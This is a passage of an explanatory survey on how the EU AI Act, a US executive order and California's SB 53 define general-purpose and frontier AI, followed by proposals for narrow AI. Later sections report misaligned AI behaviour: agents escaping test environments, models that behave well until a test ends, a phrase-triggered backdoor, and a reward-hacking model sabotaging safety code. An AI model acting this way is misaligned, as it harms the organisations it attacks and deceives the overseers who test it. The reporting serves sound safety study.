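The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a model must do them. Morris and colleagues disagreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig on both questions. Another recital gives a rule of thumb that treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data without labels from people.

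### The 10²³ criterion

In July 2025, the month before the duties began to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) proposed a more exact test. The Commission had decided that no precise list of capabilities was feasible. It adopted an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication;
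- the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The second part gives language a special status. The Commission reasoned that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Agüera y Arcas made a similar argument when he called language "AGI-complete", but the Commission needed only the weaker claim that models that generate language can usually do many things.

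A model can meet the criterion without being general-purpose, and the reverse is also possible. The guidelines give several hypothetical examples, all of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with broad training text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech and does nothing else | Yes, because it generates text | No |
| Sharpens images and does nothing else | Yes, because it generates images | No |
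| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

A model that meets the threshold is therefore expected to count as general-purpose, but whether it does depends on the breadth of its abilities. The transcription model, which the Council's wording might have included, is now excluded.

The threshold changed during drafting. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the Commission first suggested 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that its earlier examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it thought the Act shouldn't cover. That reason is sensible, but it concerns who should bear the law's burden, not how many tasks the smaller models could do. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*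 reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the final criterion and another 126 that possibly did.

The compute threshold and the older billion-parameter rule can classify the same model differently. The guidelines describe one unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, just under the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter rule covers only the first model, while the compute threshold covers only the second. Compute is probably the better guide because it reflects the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. The Commission still calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may use benchmarks in future.

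### Systemic risk

The Act has a subcategory for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The July 2026 amendments did not change that figure, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows.

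Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that they will cross it. Because developers book computing power in advance, they can learn this before training starts.

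A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the subcategory, but it has to supply the evidence. It might use forecasts or test scores to show that the model is well behind the leading models. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it treats safeguards as a way to manage the model's risk. A filter that blocks questions about viruses doesn't remove information about them from the model, and someone may get around the filter.

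The Commission can also put a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP into the subcategory. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces the criteria for this decision, starting with the number of parameters, the data and the training compute. Cost, training time or energy use can serve as a proxy for compute. Later criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Officials can therefore consider properties that training compute does not measure, as long as they are aware of the model.

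One awkward feature of this part of the law is that "high-impact" is a relative standard, and the guidelines confirm that it will change as the best models improve. Suppose a model is among the leaders in 2026 and can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A new model with the same abilities might not be among the leaders in 2029, so its developer could ask for an exemption, even though the model would be just as useful to the amateur.

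The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk *specific to* the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Under that definition, a narrow model can't pose a systemic risk, however much harm it could do. Classifying a model as narrow or general therefore has a direct legal effect, and the hardest cases are in biology.

### Working out the number

For a typical language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as

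C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the program does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token.

A language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

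6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 63 times the lower European threshold and a little under two-thirds of the higher one. The model generates text and can presumably do many tasks, so it is general-purpose, but the law doesn't presume that it has systemic risk.

Now take Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released with partners in February 2025. It learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, much as a language model predicts the next token. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to generate new stretches of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters:

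6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula is only approximate here because Evo 2 doesn't use the standard design for language models, but even a 50% error wouldn't change how any of the laws below apply to it.

Evo 2's training used more than 20 times the compute that the European criterion requires, but the model fails the other half of the criterion because DNA isn't text, speech, images or video. The closest example in the guidelines is a weather model that doesn't count as general-purpose, so Evo 2 probably doesn't either. But Evo 2 does satisfy the rule of thumb in the recital, because it has far more than a billion parameters and learned by self-supervision from a huge amount of data. The interim international report of 2024 also counted a system that did many jobs within structural biology as general-purpose. The classification depends on whether predicting the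 effects of mutations, finding genes and designing sequences are distinct tasks or all part of one task, genomics.

The table adds two other language models for comparison. The European column shows how the tests would apply to a model released today.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Below the limit | Below the limit |
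| 70-billion-parameter language model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Below the limit | Below the limit |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Below the limit | Below the limit |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Probably outside the category | About 22 times the limit for biological models | Below the limit |

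The 70-billion-parameter model could still cross the higher European threshold without getting any bigger if its developer used another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it further or to generate private training data for it. For that threshold, developers must count nearly all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

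The guidelines make an exception for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. They don't count the compute used to train the large model toward the small model's total. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and pass on many of its abilities to a small model that stays under 10²⁵. The automatic trigger wouldn't apply to the small model, though the Commission could still designate it.

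### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law covers any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

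The amendments in that package, which took effect on 27 July, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The first of those rules will apply in December 2027. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model before then, but a company that sells a narrow program for sorting job applications doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until then. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the package also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same office therefore supervises both the product and the model.

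The first serious test came when agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. By 6 December it was assessing their replies but had taken no further action, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

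Nobody in these reports disputes that the models are general-purpose. But the Act exempts research, so it may not apply to the incidents, which happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had doubted in October that the law reaches that far.

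Each side can find support in the official texts. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. But the guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and under them, providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The guidelines aren't binding, so the European Court of Justice may have to decide. If the exemption applies, the Act's strictest rules wouldn't cover the stage at which these agents caused damage.

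Gstrein (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, argued that the law's success would depend on effective enforcement and the EU's ability to adapt. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States had tried a compute threshold earlier. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report on them to the federal government, including how the companies protected the models from theft and how the models did in safety tests. The order defined dual-use foundation models as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping amateurs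 to make weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

That definition combines breadth, level and danger, and a company might need months of testing to apply it. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the order required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins.

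The lower limit reversed the usual assumption that narrow systems are less dangerous. A biological model became reportable at a thousandth of the compute set for other models because of what it specialised in. A model that designs proteins can be excellent with far less training than a chatbot needs, and its worst misuse could be much more harmful than that of an ordinary chatbot of the same size.

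The biological limit was still crude. It would have covered a model that only predicted the yield of wheat varieties from their genes. It would also have treated Evo 2 the same whether or not its training data included dangerous viruses. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, which reduced the danger but barely changed the compute. A language model that had learned virology from textbooks was subject to the higher limit, since most of its training data was ordinary text.

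Evo 2 never had to meet the requirement, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before the model came out.

### California's SB 53

With no federal rule in place, California became the most important American regulator of large models. Its first attempt, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, repeating the older argument that narrow systems can also be dangerous. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

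A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

1. A *foundation model* has broad training data, a design meant for generality of output, and the ability to adapt to many distinct tasks. The wording is nearly the same as in the European Parliament's 2023 proposal.
2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations.
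3. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

Large frontier developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines this as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few behaviours, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

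SB 53 therefore uses breadth and compute to decide which companies to regulate, and danger to decide what those companies must look for. It doesn't address the concern Newsom raised in the veto. Evo 2, for example, was trained with about a fiftieth of the threshold compute, and it probably isn't a foundation model under the law. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, so it offers less assurance of safety than SB 1047 did.

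### What the thresholds measure

None of the numbers measures a single property of a model.

| Rule | Breadth | Level | Danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose (10²³) | The main aim, checked partly by type of output | Only "competently" | Not considered | Keeps most small research models out |
| EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | Required | Relative to the best models | Part of the definition, but only for general-purpose models | Limits the rule to large developers |
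| Executive Order 14110, general limit (10²⁶) | In the definition, but not in the number | Estimated from compute | In the definition, but not in the number | Limited the rule to very large training runs |
| Executive Order 14110, biological limit (10²³) | Not required | Estimated from compute | The reason for the lower limit | Low enough to include some academic and non-profit work |
| SB 53 (10²⁶) | Required | Estimated from compute | Decides what to report | Adds a revenue test |

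Compute tracks cost most directly. The guidelines' second way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed actually used. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines assume 989 trillion operations per second at 50% use. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same calculation gives about $110,000 for 10²³ FLOP and $110 million for 10²⁶, close to the figure in SB 1047.

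This helps to explain why compute appeals to regulators. They need to know which developers to contact before a model exists, when nobody can test what it can do, and compute is about the only relevant quantity a developer can estimate at that stage. This is the best defence of using compute, and it holds even if compute is not an accurate measure of danger. The guidelines ask for an estimate within 30%, which a firm can usually manage with the formula or its own chip records, whereas a dispute over whether a model "competently" performs a "wide range" of tasks could take years.

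Compute is also related to ability. Within one family of methods, more compute usually leads to better predictions, and language models that predict better have had more skills at a higher level. Compute is harder to hide than ability, because a developer can train a model to fail tests but would struggle to hide a warehouse of chips. A compute threshold also lets small firms see at once that a law doesn't apply to them. If a model is flagged wrongly, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, and under the European rules it can then present evidence that the model isn't among the most advanced. Koessler and colleagues favoured compute as a first filter before tests of dangerous capabilities.

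The defence is persuasive for large language models but much weaker for biology, because the connection between compute and danger differs between fields and a single threshold can't suit them all. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. For Evo 2, compute predicts fairly well how capable the model is within genomics, but it predicts badly how broad its abilities are.

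The Commission has to update the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect technical progress, but whether it should go up or down depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones, while one meant to identify models that can do a particular kind of harm has to fall as methods improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could reproduce the abilities of a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. A regulator worried about bioweapons would therefore want to lower the threshold, while one worried about burdening ordinary companies would want to raise it. The law defines "high-impact" by comparison with the leading models, which favours raising it.

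### General-purpose AI and 通用人工智能

The European category also makes an old misunderstanding easier, because "general-purpose AI" sounds like "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report warned readers not to confuse the two. It noted that AGI has no universal definition but usually means a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The 2026 edition still uses "general-purpose AI" in the broader sense. A reader who missed the distinction could conclude that European law already regulates hundreds of human-level systems, or that it regulates nothing because no such system exists.

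Chinese writers use the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) for both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI", and translators can render it either way. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general", "universal" or "in common use".

The choice of translation matters most in official statements. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing risks. If the term is translated as "AGI", the statement suggests that China's leaders had adopted the goal of building a machine with the full range of human abilities, whereas "general-purpose AI" suggests that they wanted a strong domestic industry in models like ChatGPT.

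A month later, Beijing's city government used the phrase in the title of a plan that dealt largely with computing power, training data and large models, which fits the industrial meaning. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the same phrase in its Chinese name and pursues AGI in the ambitious sense. A translator has to infer the meaning from what each document proposes to do.

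Someone who cites the Politburo's words as proof that China is racing to build AGI is relying on the translator's choice. Other evidence might support the claim, such as what laboratories build and what officials fund. The ambiguity could also cause trouble in an international agreement. If two governments agreed to restrict "AGI" and the Chinese text used 通用人工智能 without defining it, one side could think the limits applied to a hypothetical machine while the other thought they covered every large language model. Negotiators could prevent this by stating in both texts how broad and how capable a system must be for the limits to apply.

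### AGI in American law

American legislators have used the term "AGI" itself, but for planning. A 2017 bill called the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which never became law, would have set up a committee to advise the government on AI. It defined narrow AI by examples such as playing strategic games and driving, much as the White House had done the year before. The bill defined AGI as a "notional future" system whose cognitive, emotional and social behaviour was at least as advanced as a person's. This was stricter than the White House definition, which mentioned only cognitive tasks. A machine that could do all of science but lacked human-level emotional and social behaviour might not have qualified.

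The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, put AGI into a statute. It required the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee's work includes forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI, considering how the military might use or defend against systems more advanced than today's, and reporting to Congress.

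That provision does not require any company to stop, report or pay anything when AGI arrives. The committee can compare the consequences of several definitions, and it can continue its work even if members disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra already meets one of them. If Congress later used the term in a law that imposed duties on developers, it would need a definition precise enough for a court to apply.

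## Proposals to keep AI narrow, and the evidence on them

Laws such as the EU's AI Act allow companies to build broad models but attach duties to them. Other proposals would limit what people build. Supporters often call the resulting systems "tools" or "narrow", but several of these proposals would limit a system's autonomy or level of capability, not its breadth.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). The institute wanted to make AGI safe by giving it goals in harmony with human values. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance that such an AGI would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the design and found no fault. He thought a machine without any such goals would be safer.

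Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which he called a tool and contrasted with an agent. The app scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

1. Both programs calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

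If programmers can separate these steps, they can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to explain. Karnofsky expected this to work for AGI too. A "tool-AGI" could plan better than any person in every field and leave the decisions to people, so the proposal limits a system's autonomy but not its breadth or level of ability. The argument doesn't depend on Google Maps being narrow.

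The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original time that a person spends checking, and *s* is how many times faster the machine's share becomes. If checking takes half the time and the machine becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times faster. However fast the machine gets, the process can't become more than twice as fast while the person still does the checking. A trading firm can avoid this limit by removing the person, but its staff may then struggle to stop faulty software like Knight Capital's before it causes large losses.

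Human checking also becomes less useful as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. Gwern reports that by about 2007 the human partners' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to think should learn more from the same resources than one with a fixed set of data. An agent can restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent should at least match the best tool.

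These are reasons to expect that people will choose agents, but they don't refute Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer. If people do choose agents, tool AI would need rules and enforcement as well as a design. Karnofsky had considered a race for power between developers and proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a later forum post, revisits Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would work as a tool by default. Early chatbots fit the forecast quite well, since they only answered questions. By 2026 companies were selling agents built on the same kind of model, as Gwern had expected. Turning a model into an agent often required little more than connecting it to other software and training it to use that software, so whether a model is a tool can depend on what its users connect it to.

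### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether general ability has to belong to a single system. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part.

Some of the services develop other services. When no existing system can do a requested task, these services interpret the request, ask for clarification, build and test a new system, and monitor it in use. The collection could eventually cover every task people want done. It resembles the "big switch" proposal of 1971, except that it can add its own specialists.

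Drexler's main example of how a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task was translation. An excellent translator needs to know about history, chemistry and psychology, so a translation service might have superhuman knowledge of the world. But its task is to turn one text into another, and ends when the translation is finished. Drexler argued that training it for quality and efficiency would focus all that knowledge on translating.

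This is also a reply to Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, an intelligent system can have a goal that lasts a few seconds and gives it no reason to gather resources or protect itself, which makes instrumental convergence less general than it seems.

Drexler's proposal limits each service's task and time horizon, but not how capable each service can be or how many kinds of task the services can cover together. It allows agents as one kind of product. Drexler acknowledged that the services could help criminals, or help someone build a dangerous AGI agent. Competition might push people to let machines make fast tactical decisions, but Drexler thought there was little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can evaluate advice.

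Drexler also expected developers to build broad abilities by combining focused ones. The leading companies instead trained single broad models and sold many services based on them. A translation app or a shop's delivery assistant may now contain a model that can do far more than its task requires.

### Can anyone test a system with no defined use?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres objected to AGI on engineering grounds. They argue in the abstract that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods, but that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Most of the paper traces the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, but the engineering argument can be assessed separately.

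Engineers can test a car's brakes because they know what brakes are for, so they can specify a speed, a road surface and a stopping distance. A system meant for everything has no such specification, so testers can't tell which conditions to try or what counts as a pass. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Gebru and Torres, calls such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" and recommends "well-defined, well-scoped" ones instead, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary. This proposal would limit a system's purpose, and with it the system's breadth, but sets no separate limit on level or autonomy.

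The argument is strong against a claim that a model is safe for every use, but weaker against the claims in companies' safety policies, which concern particular dangers. Testers do not need to list everything a model might do to check whether it can break into a well-protected network, although such tests do not cover dangers that nobody has listed.

A defined use doesn't guarantee easy testing. A driverless car has a clear purpose, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a street. MYCIN's developers avoided this difficulty by choosing a "closed world" with a limited vocabulary, but the system still had a gap in how it handled cholera.

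The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna repeated the criticism on their podcast in December 2025. They said the ten-ability definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues hides the problem that AGI is "unscoped technology" (Hanna and Bender, 2025). They have a point, since scores for ten abilities don't specify what anyone will use the system for. But the definition was meant to measure progress, which doesn't require a specified use.

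A system may also be untestable for reasons unrelated to breadth. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argued in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. They were concerned about agents that plan far ahead, which might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A test realistic enough to fool such an agent might give it a chance to do real harm. This difficulty comes from how capable and autonomous the agent is, so a narrow purpose wouldn't necessarily remove it.

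### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, reinterpreted the initials of AGI in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) as autonomy, generality and intelligence, which correspond closely to autonomy, breadth and level. Under his proposal, people could build systems strong in one or two of these, with more oversight for those strong in two. He wanted to "close the gates" to systems strong in all three, at least until developers can guarantee control.

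| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold (intelligence) or GPT-4 (generality) | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
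| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limits on risk, plus a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap |

The compute caps are a backstop in case officials misjudge the three properties. The training cap is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and ten times California's threshold for frontier models.

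Aguirre defined strong autonomy as the ability to carry out many-step tasks without much supervision. By that standard, the leading agents of 2026 are probably strong in all three properties, so the plan would put products already on the market into tier 3.

Aguirre also proposed strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system is "weak", "narrow" or "passive", usually through a safety case that an agency or auditor approves. Here "weak" means below expert level at the intended task. But the essay's glossary lists "Weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI, with AlphaFold as an example, and uses "AGI [weak]" for general systems at the average human level. Someone who applied the glossary to the liability rules could therefore call AlphaFold weak, although it is superhuman at its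 task. This would make little practical difference, since AlphaFold could qualify as narrow anyway.

Counting properties also ignores what a system is good at, which is a more serious problem. An expert virology system that only answered questions would be in tier 1, along with AlphaFold. Aguirre wrote in a footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". Biden's executive order had made a similar exception for biological models.

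A caveat in another footnote is that pushing one property very far tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

### Domain-specific superintelligence

In November 2025, the month after OpenAI agreed that Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team led by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. He explained the plan in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025).

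Suleyman's safer path was to stay "grounded in domain-specific breakthroughs". The essay mentions a "medical superintelligence" that would diagnose accurately and affordably, and advances in clean energy. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, note that Bostrom had already allowed for domain-specific superintelligence, and they count Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples, so a superintelligence in this sense can be much narrower than AGI.

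The medical example doesn't fit Suleyman's terms neatly. He promised "expert-level diagnostics", which would match the best doctors but not necessarily surpass them. Medicine is also a very wide domain. A system that could diagnose any illness would have to interpret scans, understand patients' descriptions and recognise when a problem lay outside its knowledge. In the essay, he also imagined AI companions that help with work, education and daily life, which would be broader still.

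The limit on autonomy is clearer, as Suleyman explicitly rejected open-ended autonomy, according to *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). He was also willing to limit the level of capability to some extent. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

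By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the team. Foley (2026) writes in *Microsoft 2.5* that it was building Microsoft's own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Tuning a model this way narrows its purpose but may not limit its abilities.

Erler and Müller also raise a doubt about whether several narrow superintelligences could coexist for long or whether AGI would soon follow, but they leave the question open. The answer depends partly on whether one of the narrow systems is good at designing AI. Chalmers's argument about self-amplifying abilities covers that case.

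### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues have proposed a system called "Scientist AI", which people can easily mistake for narrow AI because it wouldn't act (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part would produce theories to explain data about the world. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as the chance that a new drug damages the liver. It would be less confident when several theories fitted the data but implied different answers.

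Bengio and colleagues want this system to help with research in any field and perhaps to become superintelligent. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the chance was too high. Like Karnofsky's proposal, theirs limits the system's autonomy but not its breadth or level of capability.

Bengio and colleagues go further than Karnofsky in warning that leaving out the instruction to act may not be enough if training gives a system hidden goals, which they think can happen when a model learns to imitate or please people. Gwern had begun to take a similar worry more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. Scientist AI's training is meant to keep it from having goals about what happens after it answers. No one has shown that this would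 work at a superhuman level. A person could also still build an agent around it by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and having other software carry out the answers.

| Proposal | Breadth | Level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | No limit | No limit | People decide whether to act |
| Drexler's services | Limits each service's task, not the whole collection | No limit | Limits each service to bounded tasks |
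| Gebru and Torres's well-scoped systems | Limited by a defined use | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Aguirre's gates | Restricted when combined with the other two | Restricted when combined with the other two, with caps on compute | Restricted when combined with the other two |
| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | Favours specific domains, but includes general assistants | Second to human control | Not open-ended |
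| Bengio's Scientist AI | No limit | No limit | Answers questions only |

### Does narrow mean safe?

The best-known evidence that keeping AI narrow doesn't make it safe comes from a model for finding medicines. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model could be redirected to propose toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The researchers had not previously thought of their work as a security risk. They made none of the molecules, and producing a weapon would take much more than a proposed molecule.

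The model couldn't hold a conversation, make plans or do anything outside chemistry. It would count as narrow under nearly every definition, and it had no autonomy. The danger came from its ability in one field and from what a person might do with the results. Limiting breadth or autonomy would not have removed this danger. A model that was worse at predicting toxicity would have been worse at finding safe medicines.

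Narrowness protects much better against loss of control than against misuse, since the chemistry model, like a chess program, had no representation of the people who might switch it off. The case for narrow systems is therefore stronger for people who mainly fear misalignment than for those who mainly fear misuse. A general agent could also learn to operate a narrow model, making it part of a broader system, so assessing the narrow model alone may underestimate the risk.

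### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a general model to one job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning may also affect the model's behavior outside that job.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight questions the team selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On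 a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models fine-tuned on equally insecure code also stayed normal when the user in the examples had asked for it to teach a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as its content. One interpretation is that the training favoured a general tendency to harm the user, because that tendency would produce the examples.

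The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions with the phrase and almost none without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have judged the model safe.

Later studies found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Rates of misalignment reached 40%, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns inside GPT-4o that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and became more active after the harmful training. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour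 restored the model.

Those experiments used deliberately harmful data. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a more realistic case, in which a model learned by trial and error to cheat on programming tasks during training. When researchers later asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. This again suggests that a model generalises from what an action seems to imply about its character.

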